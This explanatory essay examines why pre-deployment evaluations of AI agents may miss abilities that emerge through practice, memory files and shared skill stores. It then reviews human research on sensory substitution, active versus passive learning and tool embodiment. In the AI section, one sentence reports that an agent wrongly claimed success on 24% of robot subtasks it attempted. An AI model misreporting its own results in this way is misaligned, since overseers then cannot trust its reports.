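# Capabilities that appear only after an AI practises with new interfaces

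## What a pre-deployment evaluation measures and what practice could change

In a pre-deployment evaluation, a developer or an outside body tests what an artificial intelligence system can do before it is released or first used. Many of these evaluations now test agents, which are language models connected to tools so that they can act over many steps instead of only answering questions. An agent senses and acts through an interface, such as a set of commands, a software tool, a camera feed or a robot arm. People are often clumsy with a new tool and improve as they use it. If AI agents do too, a short test may miss abilities that appear only some time after release.

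Suppose an agent must move a robot arm using unfamiliar commands, with no manual to show which joint each command moves. It fails on its first try and succeeds on its twentieth. Which result should a decision about release rest on? *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same case to explain why learning matters in deployment, because the agent has to send commands and watch the motion that follows.

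Practice has already produced a similar change in simulation. In *RoboARCade*, Sharma, Hu and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra direct simulated robot arms from camera images. The agent failed all five trials of one task. It then wrote itself instructions based on those failures, and new sessions that began by reading them succeeded 60% of the time. After one more revision, and still with no retraining of the model, the agent succeeded in all five trials.

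The zero in that experiment is first-use performance, which is how well an agent does on its first attempts with an interface. The five out of five is practised performance, which means little unless the amount of practice is reported with it. Which of the two should guide a release depends largely on what the released agent can retain between sessions. An agent that retains nothing will start each session at about its first-use level. If it can save notes, its performance on the twentieth try is a better guide to how well it will eventually work for users.

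### Elicitation and the upper limit of ability

Evaluators already know that a model's first plain answer can understate its ability, so they use prompts, tools, software or further training to draw out its best performance. This is called elicitation. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, does this for risks such as cyberattacks and criminal misuse. According to AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the reason to aim for the upper limit of performance is that a skilled or malicious user may get more out of a model than a casual tester does, and an assessment based on casual testing would then underestimate the risk. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance by the same amount as training with five to twenty times as much computation.

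One of the main techniques is to place the model inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and a loop of actions (many papers call it a harness). Others are writing prompts that break a task into parts, giving the model access to a command line, having several copies of the model criticise one another, and choosing the best of several candidate answers. AISI's examples do not include long practice, in which the model uses the same interface repeatedly and keeps what it learns.

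So a low score needs careful reading. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim that omits how testers elicited the performance is really a claim about a testing configuration. It also reports that METR, an independent evaluation group, found that the elicitation method mattered much more than the model version on certain agent tasks. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) similarly treats its own scores as a conservative lower bound. The study let models work longer and resubmit answers, but only within one simple scaffold.

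Psychologists distinguish competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, what a person shows on a particular occasion. A child who understands that other people can hold false beliefs may still fail a test of that understanding because the wording of the question confused her. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies this distinction to comparisons between people and models, and notes that these can be unequal because the human participants may get instructions and practice trials while the models get neither.

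Practice makes the distinction harder to apply. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a philosophical definition under which a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it tried. The agent with the robot arm tried on Monday and failed. Under a strict reading, it lacked the capability then and had it on Friday, though its developer changed nothing in the model. It already had the capability to learn to use the arm on Monday, but a test of a few attempts does not measure that.

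### Where an agent keeps what it learns

Practice here means repeated action through an interface, with feedback, where the agent keeps something it learned (the carry-over) for later attempts. A language model can keep the carry-over in three main places, which differ in what happens to it when a session ends.

| Place | What it holds | When the session ends | How a tester resets it |
|---|---|---|---|
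| The current context | The text and images now in front of the model, including its recent actions and their results | It is gone, unless the scaffold saves a copy | Start a new session |
| Notes and written skills outside the model | Records of past attempts, lessons in plain language, working programs | They remain, and a later session can load them | Empty or disconnect the store |
| The weights | The model's learned parameters, which training adjusts | Any change remains and acts without a lookup | Restore the earlier weights |

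The scheme follows *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), which adds a fourth place, the model's stored internal activations. Each place has its own weakness. A long context crowds out relevant information, and performance can fall as the context grows. An external store can fill up with stale or conflicting entries, so the agent no longer finds a useful note that is still there. Changes to the weights take more resources to make, are hard to undo, and can damage abilities the model already had.

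Most agents in use today rely on the external store. *Memento-Skills* (2026) attributes this to the cost and complexity of continually updating the weights, which lead most developers to deploy agents with fixed weights, so anything new has to be stored outside them. The agent fetches a relevant skill, acts on it, and rewrites it based on the result. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) objects that an ability of this sort still depends on the external file. If the file is removed, the agent is a beginner again. The objection is fair for the model, but it gives little reassurance about a deployed system, which normally has the file.

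*Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with fixed weights that explores a robot through its sensing and control interface and writes programs to run it. On eleven tasks with simulated robot hands, the programs succeeded on average 31.9% of the time when the agent had two practice episodes per task, 86.9% with eight and 96.7% with thirty-two. A test that stopped after two episodes would have found about a third of the success rate the agent reached with thirty-two. Plotted against the amount of practice, such figures form a learning curve, which an evaluator might try to fit and extend.

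Files can also pass from one agent to another. Huang and colleagues keep a shared repository, to which a program is added only after it has worked without supervision. Agents in later sessions load these programs instead of rediscovering the same behaviour, so one agent's practice can improve another's performance on first use. Some months after release, the system may therefore do things that it could not do when evaluators tested it, even if its weights are unchanged.

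### Repeated attempts and practice

A success on the twentieth try does not yet show that the agent learned anything. It may have been lucky. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and no attempt affects another, then all of k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and the chance of at least one success is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper on OpenAI's programming model Codex, made pass@k widely known. This measure is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of success on each attempt. The chance that all ten of its first attempts fail is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the chance of at least one success is about 40%. With twenty attempts, it is about 64%. The agent learns nothing along the way, so its eleventh attempt still has a 5% chance of success.

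In a real test nobody knows p. The Codex paper's estimator takes n attempts, of which c succeeded, and computes the chance that k of them picked at random include a success:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With one success in twenty attempts, the estimate for ten attempts is 50%, because a random ten of the twenty include the successful attempt half the time. Putting 1/20 into the simpler formula would give 40%, and the paper shows that this formula consistently underestimates. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses that both versions need independent attempts, but practice is meant to make later attempts depend on earlier ones.

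An agent that learns may reach a 60% success rate on a single attempt. An agent stuck at 5% needs eighteen attempts for the same chance of at least one success, and someone then has to identify which attempt worked. For a computer program, an automatic test can do this, and failed attempts use only computing time. A robot arm's failed attempts happen in the physical world. The agent can't always judge its own success correctly either. In the *RoboARCade* tests with a 3D visual interface, Astra wrongly claimed success on 24% of the subtasks it attempted.

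The formula also helps to judge whether luck explains the experiment with the five failures. If Astra's chance of success had stayed at some constant p, the probability of five failures in the first batch and five successes in the last would be (1 − p)^5 × p^5, which is at most about one in a thousand. This task stood out among the benchmark's 22 because it had no successes at all, but multiplying by 22 to allow for that selection still gives only about 2%. Luck is therefore a poor explanation, although five trials are far too few to estimate the success rate after practice precisely.

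Applying the formula to an average over many tasks can give misleading results. Sharma and colleagues report that, within single trials, Astra completed 34% of subtasks on the first try and 43% within two. If every subtask had the same independent 34% chance on each try, two tries would have given 56%. The actual figure was lower because the easy subtasks were completed on the first try, leaving the hard ones, and the agent never reached some subtasks at all. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) therefore computes pass@k for each problem separately and then averages the results.

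The cleaner way to find what practice adds is to run the same agent twice, once with its accumulated experience and once after a reset. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* writes the difference at time t as

ΔP(t) = P_stateful(t) − P_reset(t)

When an agent is compared with and without practice, the model, tools and computing budget have to be the same, or the gain may come from something else, such as a longer prompt. Li and colleagues made this kind of comparison with text games, where the agent either lost everything between games or kept full records of earlier ones. Repetition without records brought little or no improvement. From the early games to the late ones, Kimi K3's scores rose by 0.3 points and Claude Opus 5's fell by 5.1. With records, their scores rose by 16.9 and 11.4 points respectively.

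### Three explanations for the improvement

A reset comparison can show that experience helped without showing how. Practice may have given the agent a new ability or uncovered one it already had. Or the agent may have been competent all along, and practice only helped it work around the faults of a poor interface.

The case that practice creates an ability is strongest where the model could not have known the answer beforehand. Li and colleagues invented the rules of their games for this reason. In one game, a player gets promoted by stealing a colleague's lunch, and hard work does not help. An agent that discovers this rule has learned something new. It is less clear whether knowing one odd rule amounts to a new ability, because the agent was already skilled at testing guesses.

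On familiar tasks, it is hard to rule out that practice only uncovers an ability the model already had. Li and colleagues note that a higher score on such tasks may mean the model has learned a new rule or only recovered something from its original training. Evaluators lean towards the second explanation when they speak, as AISI does, of unlocking latent abilities. This explanation can be tested, because if the ability was already there, a good hint or many independent attempts should sometimes bring it out without practice. Researchers use the term "capability boundary" for the set of problems a model can solve at least once in unlimited independent attempts.

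A poor interface can greatly reduce a model's performance. *Know Your Body* (Lou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that writes with a pen. The model knows what to write, but its commands position the end of the arm, not the tip of the pen. With a scaffold that supplied relations like the one between arm and pen tip, the model completed 75% of trials on four real-robot tasks, compared with 25% with the standard scaffold. The model had the same fixed weights under both scaffolds and did not learn between trials. In *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a simple movable cursor that reported the object and distance under it raised the success rate of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on ten tasks from 6% to 32%.

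Yet better interfaces do not always help much. In the *RoboARCade* tests, a 3D visual workspace raised Claude Fable 5.1's score by 6.8 percentage points over plain colour and depth images, but GPT-6 Astra's by only 1.5. The distinction between interface and practice is also not entirely sharp. Lou and colleagues built their scaffold's picture of the robot's body partly from a recording of the robot doing something else. If an agent had learned the relations in that picture by trial and error and saved them in a file, it would count as practised.

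The three explanations need different tests. An evaluator who thinks the interface is the problem can replace it before release and see whether the first-use score rises. One who suspects hidden abilities can try better prompts and more attempts. If practice creates the ability, neither test will find it, and the evaluator has to let the agent practise without knowing beforehand how much practice is enough or whether it will help. Berman and colleagues had models plan a robot's whole route from a map, with practice runs first. Mythos Preview did well on an easy course after one example, but on a harder course it completed no trials even after twenty practice runs.

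People also often start badly and end up doing well when they receive camera images as vibrations on the skin, or have to work with an unfamiliar tool or an extra limb. Experimenters can follow that improvement from the first hour and check whether a person has gained a new skill or found a new way to use an old one. An AI agent's late success doesn't by itself show which of these happened.

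## Experiments on perceiving through a substitute sense

Sensory substitution uses one sense to deliver information that normally arrives through another, for example by turning camera images into sounds or vibrations on the skin. Researchers developed it mainly to help blind people. It is also useful for studying practice, because an adult who tries such a device for the first time has never used anything like it.

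Paul Bach-y-Rita and his colleagues in San Francisco built the best-known device in the 1960s. *Seeing with the skin* (White, Saunders and colleagues, 1970) describes how it works. The user turns two wheels to aim a television camera with a zoom lens, mounted on a tripod. Circuits reduce the picture to a grid of 20 × 20 points. Each point controls one of 400 small vibrators in the back of a dental chair, against which the user leans. A vibrator buzzes, at 60 hertz, only when its point is bright. The vibrators are 12 millimetres apart and cover a square of skin about 25 centimetres across. A white triangle on a dark screen therefore produces a triangle of vibration on the user's back. The triangle slides in the opposite direction when the user turns the camera, and grows when the user zooms in.

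The group tested 30 blind people, 25 of them blind from birth, and more than 50 sighted people, who used the chair blindfolded. Some tasks needed almost no practice. Newcomers could centre the image of a white disc on their backs by moving the camera, and could say which way a stripe was moving.

Telling a circle, a square and a triangle apart was harder. With the camera fixed and nobody correcting their answers, participants were still close to chance (one in three) after 60 trials. With correction, they reached 60% accuracy after 54 trials and took about six seconds to answer. When they could also sweep the camera across the shapes, they got every answer right in the third block of 18 trials, taking a second or less for each.

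These figures do not isolate the effect of moving the camera. Correction seems to have raised accuracy well above chance before anyone moved the camera, and no group moved it without correction. White and colleagues also do not say how many people were in each condition, or whether the same people went through all three in turn. If the same people did, some of the final gain may have come from extra trials.

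Seven people who were blind from birth each spent more than 40 hours with the device. They learned to identify about 25 things, including a coffee cup, a telephone and a stuffed animal. A new object could take them 15 minutes to identify at first, but by its fifth presentation they often needed only ten seconds. They also identified new objects faster as the collection grew, so they were learning how to explore as well as what each object felt like. Later they could describe how several objects were arranged on a table, even when some partly hid others.

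Moving the camera also changed what people said they felt. They described feelings on their backs when the camera was fixed, but objects in front of them when they moved it. Some ducked when a turn of the zoom lever suddenly enlarged the image.

The group at first concluded that people could recognise little or no form with a fixed camera, but later withdrew that conclusion. Six blind users with 15 to 40 hours of experience judged whether a pattern of stripes was vertical or horizontal. They were free to scan but hardly moved the camera, and they did about as well as six sighted people looking at the patterns on a screen. Together, the twelve participants made one error in 480 judgements. When judging which way a checkerboard sloped, the blind users all scanned a great deal and were right 83% of the time, compared with 97% for the sighted group. So practised users needed to move the camera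 for some judgements but not for others. This doesn't show that they could have learned the stripe task with a fixed camera, since they had already spent many hours moving it.

Later reviews give training times of the same order. Lenay, Gapenne and colleagues (2004) report in *Sensory Substitution* that people need about 50 trials to recognise simple shapes perfectly, and about ten hours to recognise ordinary objects in different orientations within five seconds. Deroy and Auvray (2012), in *Reading the World through the Skin and Ears*, cite an estimate of about eight hours to reach a reasonable level with a device that delivers the image to the tongue. They also say that most users of tactile devices can walk around and avoid obstacles within an hour or two.

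Practised users could transfer the skill to a different area of skin. Lenay and colleagues report that experimenters could move the vibrators from the chest to the back and replace a hand-held camera with one mounted on spectacles, and practised users would again perceive objects at a distance within a few seconds.

### Attributing a sensation to a distant object

Psychologists call it "distal attribution" when a person attributes a sensation to a separate object outside the body. A blind person does this when they feel the kerb at the end of their cane rather than in their hand. In most experiments with substitution devices, users know that there is a camera, and their tasks imply that there is something to find. In 1986, Epstein, Bach-y-Rita and two colleagues removed these hints. Blindfolded people who knew nothing about the device wore a camera on their heads that controlled vibrations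 on one finger. They noticed that their movements affected the vibrations, but they never inferred that there was a distant object.

Auvray, Hanneton and colleagues (2005), in *There is something out there*, suspected that distal attribution has several parts. A person might notice that movement and sensation go together without supposing that an object causes the sensation, or without placing that object in a space where it could be somewhere else. They tested this with sixty students, who knew only that they would hear new sounds and judge some explanations of them.

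Each student wore a blindfold and headphones with a hidden webcam on top. Software divided the camera's picture into 200 patches and gave each a tone. The patch's brightness set the tone's loudness, its height in the picture set the pitch, and its horizontal position set the balance between the ears. There were five groups of twelve. One group moved a glowing cube on the end of a lever, and another did the same with small lights in the background. A third group held a glowing ball, and a fourth could only move their own bodies in front of a glowing cube on a table. The control group made the same kinds of movement but heard recordings from earlier participants.

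After fifteen minutes of prescribed movements and five of free exploration, the students scored seven explanations from 0 to 10. The correct one was that a device on the head filmed a glowing object and turned the image into sound. The others included sensors that turned head and hand positions directly into sound, and a computer that played sounds at random.

The four groups whose movements changed the sound gave an average rating of 5.3 to the five explanations that linked sound to movement and 1.4 to the two that did not. The controls did the opposite, with averages of 2.3 and 6.7. So people readily noticed the link. But the true explanation scored only 5.2, below the position-sensor explanation at 6.4. Then the students held a sheet of cardboard in front of their faces and moved it up and down, which repeatedly cut off the sound from the object. The rating for the true explanation rose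 to 7.3, and the rating for the position-sensor explanation fell to 5.4. Among those who had only moved their bodies in front of the cube, the rating for the true explanation rose from 5.4 to 7.8.

The control group is a useful comparison because its members moved as much as the others, but the sounds did not follow their movements, so moving did not help them find an object. The effect of the cardboard is less certain. Everyone used it in a second session, after repeating the earlier movements, and no group had a second session without it, so extra practice may explain part of the change. The scores were also based on students' explanations, which may not show what they perceived. A student might work out that there was a camera and still hear only tones in the headphones.

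People can locate an object even with a single point of stimulation. Lenay and colleagues attached a light sensor to one finger and connected it to an on-off vibrator in the other hand. After several minutes of moving the arm freely, blindfolded people could indicate a lamp's direction and approximate distance. When they stopped moving, the impression of a distant object disappeared. If the experimenters triggered the vibrator independently of people's movements, they felt only a vibration on the skin.

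Siegle and Warren used a similar device in 2010 to study how people judge distance. As Briscoe (2015) describes in *Bodily Action and Distal Attribution in Sensory Substitution*, a light sensor on the index finger switched on a motor on the participant's back whenever the finger pointed at a lamp. Participants learned to sweep their arms back and forth and estimate the distance to the lamp, which the experimenters placed at different points along a 193-centimetre track.

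Siegle and Warren explain the ability by triangulation. The vibration begins when the finger points at the lamp, and the person can feel where the arm is and which way it points at that moment. Suppose the finger points straight ahead at the lamp from one position. After the hand moves 40 centimetres sideways, the finger has to turn inwards by an angle θ to point at the lamp again. The distance to the lamp is then

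d = 40 cm / tan θ

An angle of 22 degrees gives a distance of about one metre, and 14 degrees gives about 1.6 metres. A person doesn't have to calculate this consciously, but they do have to move their arm, because holding it still gives only one direction, which isn't enough to determine a distance.

### Active and passive exposure

A person who stops sweeping the arm loses both control and information, so these experiments cannot separate their effects. Separating them requires giving a passive learner the same stimulation as an active one. Richard Held and Alan Hein tried this with kittens in 1963. They raised the kittens in the dark and put them in pairs in a lit carousel for three hours a day. One kitten walked around, and a linkage moved the other, which was kept from walking, in the same way, so that both received equivalent visual stimulation.

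Held and Hein then tested the kittens on a visual cliff, which has a shallow edge on one side and what looks like a deep drop on the other. The active kittens distinguished the two sides, but the passive ones showed no sign of doing so. Held and Hein concluded that self-produced movement is crucial for developing visual skills.

In 1970, Hein and colleagues found the same contrast within single animals. Each kitten used one eye while it moved itself and the other eye while the apparatus carried it. On the visual cliff, the kittens succeeded only with the eye they had used while moving themselves. The original result is therefore hard to explain as a general reluctance to move among carried kittens.

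In 1988, Walk and colleagues tested another explanation, that carried kittens paid less attention to their surroundings. Some passive kittens watched toy cars race around a track, and others operated a go-cart by lifting their heads to close a switch. Both groups learned to discriminate depth on the visual cliff. Kittens with similar exposure to light but less to hold their attention did not. The result is strong evidence that a kitten can learn without walking. It is weaker evidence that a wholly passive animal can learn, because the kittens could still move their heads, and those in the go-cart controlled when it moved.

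Research on people wearing prisms went through a similar change. Prisms that shift the view sideways make people misjudge where things are, but people learn to correct for this with practice. In 1958, Held and Hein compared people who moved a visible hand with others whose hand an experimenter moved at the same rate. Only those who moved the hand themselves adapted. Briscoe cites later experiments in which people adapted when somebody else moved them, or without moving at all, when there was a conspicuous difference between where a limb looked and where it felt. Moving the limb oneself still helps, because people feel its position more accurately when they are moving it.

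People who control their own movements do not always adapt to altered vision. In a 1964 experiment by Held and Mikaelian, people wearing prisms adapted when they walked, but not when they moved themselves in a wheelchair. Held and Mikaelian concluded that people have to practise the particular behaviour that needs correcting.

### Why moving the camera helps

Susan Hurley and Alva Noë (2003) think that action teaches a person how sensation changes with movement. When someone approaches an object, its image in the eye grows, and when they turn to the right, the image shifts to the left. The same rules hold for the patch of vibration on the back of a person using Bach-y-Rita's device, but not for ordinary touch. According to Hurley and Noë, users have to move the camera to gain a practical grasp of these rules, and their experience comes to resemble vision because the device and the eye share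 the same rules.

Briscoe agrees that moving the camera helps but disagrees about the reason. In his view, a person's perceptual system has to infer the most probable cause of the vibrations. Vibrations felt on the back normally come from something touching it, so touch is the default explanation. A user who turns the camera and feels the pattern shift has evidence against this, because turning a camera does not usually change what is pressing on someone's back.

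Invented figures (Briscoe gives none) show how such an inference could work. Suppose the odds against a distant scene start at 1,000 to 1, and a shift matching the camera's movement is ten times as likely if there is a distant scene as it would be by coincidence. Each independent match multiplies the odds in favour of the scene by ten, so the odds are even after three matches and 10 to 1 in favour after four. If somebody else moves the camera and the user cannot tell where it is pointing, the same shifts occur on the skin, but the user has nothing to match them with, so the odds stay about where they were.

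On Briscoe's account, moving the camera also helps users work out where things are relative to their bodies. The image contains clues to where things are relative to the camera, but users also have to know where the camera is. People who move the camera themselves know this from their own movements. Briscoe argues that a passive user could in principle get the same information another way, and would then not need to control the camera.

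Explaining how a device works can replace some practice with it. In a 2008 study, Kim and Zatorre used the vOICe, a program that scans an image from left to right and turns it into sound, with higher pitch for higher positions and greater loudness for brighter points. Briscoe reports that untrained, blindfolded people identified images at above-chance rates if someone had explained these rules to them.

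This result counts against the claim that people can get nothing from such a device until they have acted through it. Hurley and Noë make a narrower claim, about perceiving a layout of objects in surrounding space. Someone who hears a rising tone, remembers the rule and works out that the picture shows a diagonal line may perceive nothing at a distance. The result doesn't particularly favour Briscoe either, because the participants learned how pictures become sounds, and knowing that doesn't tell anyone where a camera is pointing.

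In *Stepping on Obstacles with a Sensory Substitution Device on the Lower Leg*, Lobo, Travieso and colleagues (2014) compared two kinds of practice with a device that had 32 vibrators along the shin. Each vibrator pointed in its own direction and vibrated more strongly the closer the nearest surface was in that direction. Twenty people wearing the device had to walk up to and step onto a cardboard box whose height and distance varied. All of them wore blindfolds for 36 trials before practice and 36 afterwards. The practice lasted 144 trials, which half the participants did blindfolded and half with normal vision.

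An error was a kick against the front of the box or a step that came down too early. Across both groups, errors fell from 0.66 to 0.43 per trial, and the time per trial fell from 9.1 to 7.4 seconds. Those who had practised in blindfolds improved more.

| Practice | Errors per trial, before | Errors per trial, after | Spread of the distance at which the foot left the ground, before | Spread, after |
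|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blindfolded | 0.7 | 0.4 | 22.3 cm | 14.6 cm |
| With vision | 0.6 | 0.5 | 14.2 cm | 17.7 cm |

Both groups walked by themselves and could feel the vibrations change as their legs moved, so they had the movement that Hurley and Noë require and the information about position that Briscoe requires. But only one group needed the vibrations to complete the task. Lobo and colleagues suggest that people who can rely on one kind of feedback come to depend on it, and do worse when it disappears. On that reading, being active and having the information available are not enough unless the learner also uses the information.

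The comparison has weaknesses. Each group had only ten people. The blindfolded group began with a much larger spread, so it had more room to improve, and it also practised under the same conditions as the final test. Participants tended to lift the foot high enough for any box, and the height of their steps was only weakly related to the height of the box, so a successful step did not show that someone had perceived the whole box.

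### Limits of the devices and of the evidence

Users of these devices still perceive much less than people with normal sight. White and colleagues blamed the display, whose 400 points make a crude picture. Deroy and Auvray doubt that better technology will close the gap. They point out that users are slower and less accurate than people using an ordinary sense, that they still have to make more effort, and that nobody has shown that they can track several objects at once. This comparison is partly unfair, because users have had only hours of training with the devices, compared with a lifetime of seeing or hearing. But touch conveys less spatial detail than vision, and training may not overcome that.

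Few blind people use the devices in everyday life. Lenay and colleagues mention the weight of the equipment and its price, which was $45,000 for one commercial system. They also report that users who had hoped to experience what sighted people talk about were disappointed to find that the new images carried no emotion. This was true even when a man blind from birth perceived an image of his wife.

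Kilian, Neugebauer and colleagues (2022) write in *The Unfolding Space Glove* that the field still lacks a real breakthrough. Their device uses a depth camera and nine vibrating motors on the back of the hand, and its parts cost about $600. Eight blind and six blindfolded sighted people quickly learned to use it and completed every obstacle course, but they were slower than with a white cane. Years of cane use could explain this for the blind participants, but the sighted participants had used neither aid before and trained with both.

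Deroy and Auvray also criticise how researchers interpret the results of training. Most researchers assume that using a device is like having a sense, and this assumption influences the experiments they design and the evidence they emphasise. For example, the literature on distal attribution repeatedly cites one philosophy student's description of how the sensations left his back, though Deroy and Auvray would like to see more psychophysical tests. In *Sensory Substitution is Substitution* (2015), Martin and Le Corre accept that some users undergo this change, but deny that it amounts to seeing. They argue that these users become aware of spatial information, such as shape and distance, which is not exclusive to vision.

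Some physiological evidence counts against Hurley and Noë's claim that the experience of using the tongue device comes to resemble vision. Kupers and colleagues trained people to use the device and then magnetically stimulated their visual cortex. Three of the eight participants who had been blind from an early age, and one of the five who had lost their sight later, felt something on the tongue. This result does not count against Hurley and Noë's account of how people learn to use the device.

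Deroy and Auvray compare the skill to reading. A child who learns to read can recognise in print the words she already knows from speech. Similarly, a person who recognises a right angle through the vOICe already knows what a right angle is. Kim and Zatorre found that users identify new objects faster when the objects belong to a category from the training. If the comparison is right, much of what looks like a new ability is existing knowledge that practice has made available through a new interface, although a child who cannot read yet would still fail a reading test, however many words she knew.

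Most training combines active use of the device with explicit teaching of how it works, so an improvement over ten hours doesn't show how much each contributed.

### What could show that practice has to be active

To choose between Hurley and Noë's account and Briscoe's, an experimenter would need a passive user who knows where the camera is pointing. A motor could turn the camera while the user rests a hand on it and feels each movement. The user would receive the same images and corrections as an active partner, and would have a reason to pay attention. If Briscoe is right, the user should learn to locate objects about as well as the partner, but if Hurley and Noë are right, the user should continue to feel patterns on the skin. None of these experiments included such a group. Held and Hein's carried kittens did not control their own movement, but they may also have paid less attention.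 Auvray and colleagues' controls moved freely but heard sounds unrelated to their movements. Lobo and colleagues had no passive group.

A passive user who learned to locate objects might still not learn how to explore with the device, as active users do. Before practice, the participants in Lobo and colleagues' experiment kept the shin at a fairly constant angle as they approached the box. Afterwards they tilted it back and forth more just before lifting the foot, which changed the pattern of vibration and may have helped them find the edge. Lenay and colleagues likewise found that experienced users explore shapes with recognisable strategies, which people have to learn to perceive quickly and reliably. Someone whose camera is always controlled by another person could learn what the vibrations mean, but would get no practice in deciding where to point it next.

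## Experiments on tools, extra limbs and brain-computer interfaces

Sensory substitution devices give users new ways to perceive, while tools, extra limbs and brain-computer interfaces give them new ways to act. Researchers studying these new ways to act can measure the user's performance or changes in the user's brain. Most experiments on tools measured how the brain represents the space around the body, which is a poor guide to skill.

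Peripersonal space is the zone close to the body where the brain combines touch with sight and hearing. Some neurons in a monkey's brain respond both to a touch on the hand and to the sight of something near it, usually within about 30 centimetres. The region where seeing an object makes such a neuron respond is called its visual receptive field, and this region moves with the hand.

In 1996, Iriki and two colleagues recorded from neurons in macaques that used a rake to pull in food from beyond their reach. *The Role of Motor Learning in Spatial Adaptation near a Tool* (Brown, Doole and Malfait, 2011) describes the results. After five minutes of raking, neurons whose receptive fields had covered only the hand also responded to things at the tip of the rake. Neurons linked to the shoulder, whose fields had covered the reach of the arm, now covered the longer reach of arm and rake together.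 Holding the rake without using it had no such effect. Iriki and colleagues concluded that the brain now treated the rake as part of the forearm. Such changes in how the brain represents the body and nearby space are called tool embodiment.

Macaques need about two weeks of intensive training to learn to use a rake, according to *Triadic (ecological, neural, cognitive) niche construction*, and the monkeys whose receptive fields enlarged within five minutes had already had that training. The fields shrank again when the monkeys went back to taking food by hand, as *The parietal lobe evolution and the emergence of material culture* reports, but the monkeys presumably did not forget how to rake each time. So the receptive fields grew and shrank within minutes, much faster than the monkeys learned the skill.

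Farnè and colleagues found a similar effect in a patient with damage to the right side of the brain. The patient had visual-tactile extinction, a condition in which people can miss a touch on the left hand if something appears near the right hand at the same moment. Something that appears further away interferes less. After the patient had used a tool to rake in distant objects for five minutes, something appearing at the tip of the tool also interfered. Only holding the tool for five minutes did not have this effect.

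That was a single case, but a later experiment with several patients linked the effect to the tool each had trained with. Patients trained with a 60-centimetre tool showed more interference at the tip when holding that tool than when holding a 30-centimetre one, and those trained with the shorter tool showed the opposite.

The effect does not last long in beginners. Martel, Cardinali and colleagues (2016) report in *Tool-use* that it disappeared in patients after a few minutes of passive holding. They also describe blindfolded sighted people who explored their surroundings with a blind person's cane. Their peripersonal space extended towards the tip of the cane within minutes, but had shrunk back by the next day. In blind people who used a cane every day, it extended as soon as they picked one up, but not when they held a handle of the same weight that gave them no extra reach.

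### Whether the user has to act

For some years, researchers broadly agreed that people have to use a tool, not just hold it, before the space near its tip becomes peripersonal. In *Tool use moves the peri-personal space from the hand to the tip*, Saneyoshi, Takayama and Michimata (2023) found the same with 26 students and a small hockey stick. When the students first held the stick, they noticed a target equally quickly wherever it appeared. After three minutes of a hockey-like game, they responded seven milliseconds faster to targets near the head of the stick than to those near the hand.

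But when the tip of a tool strikes something, the user also feels a knock in the hand and at the same moment sees or hears the impact some distance away. In *Extending peripersonal space representation without tool-use*, Serino, Canzoneri and colleagues (2015) tested whether this coincidence would be enough to extend peripersonal space without a tool.

The researchers first simulated, on a computer, a neuron that received signals about touches on the hand and sounds in the space around it. The connections from distant sounds were too weak to make the neuron fire. The simulation then ran 30 pairings of a touch on the hand with a sound 80 centimetres away. Its learning rule strengthened connections between cells that were active together and weakened them when the activity did not match. Because the touch made the neuron fire while the distant sound was playing, the connection from that sound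 grew stronger, until the sound could make the neuron fire by itself. The simulated boundary of peripersonal space moved from about 60 to about 83 centimetres from the hand. It hardly moved when the touches and sounds were not synchronised.

Sixteen students then had similar training in two sessions of about five minutes each. Blindfolded, they felt taps on a fingertip while they heard a recording of a pencil tapping a table about a metre away. To find the boundary of each student's peripersonal space, Serino and colleagues timed responses to a touch on the hand while a noise seemed to approach. The noise speeds up the response only when it seems close. It sped up responses at the nearest three of five distances before the training and at the nearest four afterwards. On another day, the same students felt the taps and heard the sounds half a second apart, and the boundary did not move.

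The effect was small. Responses became 27 milliseconds faster at the distance that crossed the boundary, but they also became 14 to 20 milliseconds faster at the three nearer distances, so only about ten milliseconds were specific to the change in space. Serino and colleagues also report a shift after one kind of training and none after the other, but they do not report a direct test of whether the two results differed. Even so, the result matched the simulation's prediction, and the students had not held a tool or reached for anything.

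Galli, Noel and colleagues (2015), in *The wheelchair as a full-body tool extending the peripersonal space*, compared active and passive wheelchair use. They divided 36 students, all new to wheelchairs, into three groups of twelve. One group steered a wheelchair through about 13 minutes of turns, doorways and obstacles. An experimenter pushed the second group through the same exercises, and pushed the third group while they wore blindfolds.

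The boundary moved only for the passengers who could see, from about 55 to 70 centimetres in front of them and from about 70 to 85 centimetres behind. Galli and colleagues suggest that the drivers were too busy controlling an unfamiliar machine to take in the space further away. The drivers did report paying more attention to protecting themselves and the wheelchair.

This evidence is weaker than the contrast between the groups suggests. The overall test for a difference between the three kinds of training just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.058). The groups' boundaries also differed by up to about 20 centimetres before training, more than the shift that training seemed to cause.

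Martel and colleagues mention two more ways to change peripersonal space without using a tool: holding a tool while watching somebody else use one, and reaching for an object with a bare hand. So using a tool is probably not always necessary. Action may matter mainly because it normally makes the touch and the distant event happen together.

Other experiments, however, found an effect only when people moved the tool themselves. Brown and colleagues had an experimenter move people's arms so that a tool they were holding pointed at targets. These people saw the tip move and felt their arms move with it, but they did not become faster at noticing things near the tool, as people who did the pointing themselves did. *How Tool-Use Shapes Body Metric Representation* likewise reports that passive tool movements, which people neither prepared nor controlled, failed to produce the effects of active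 ones. The results might differ because Serino and colleagues timed responses to touch, while Brown and colleagues timed responses to sight. Guided pointing also lacks the sharp knock that Serino and colleagues paired with a distant sound. Nobody has yet shown which of these differences matters.

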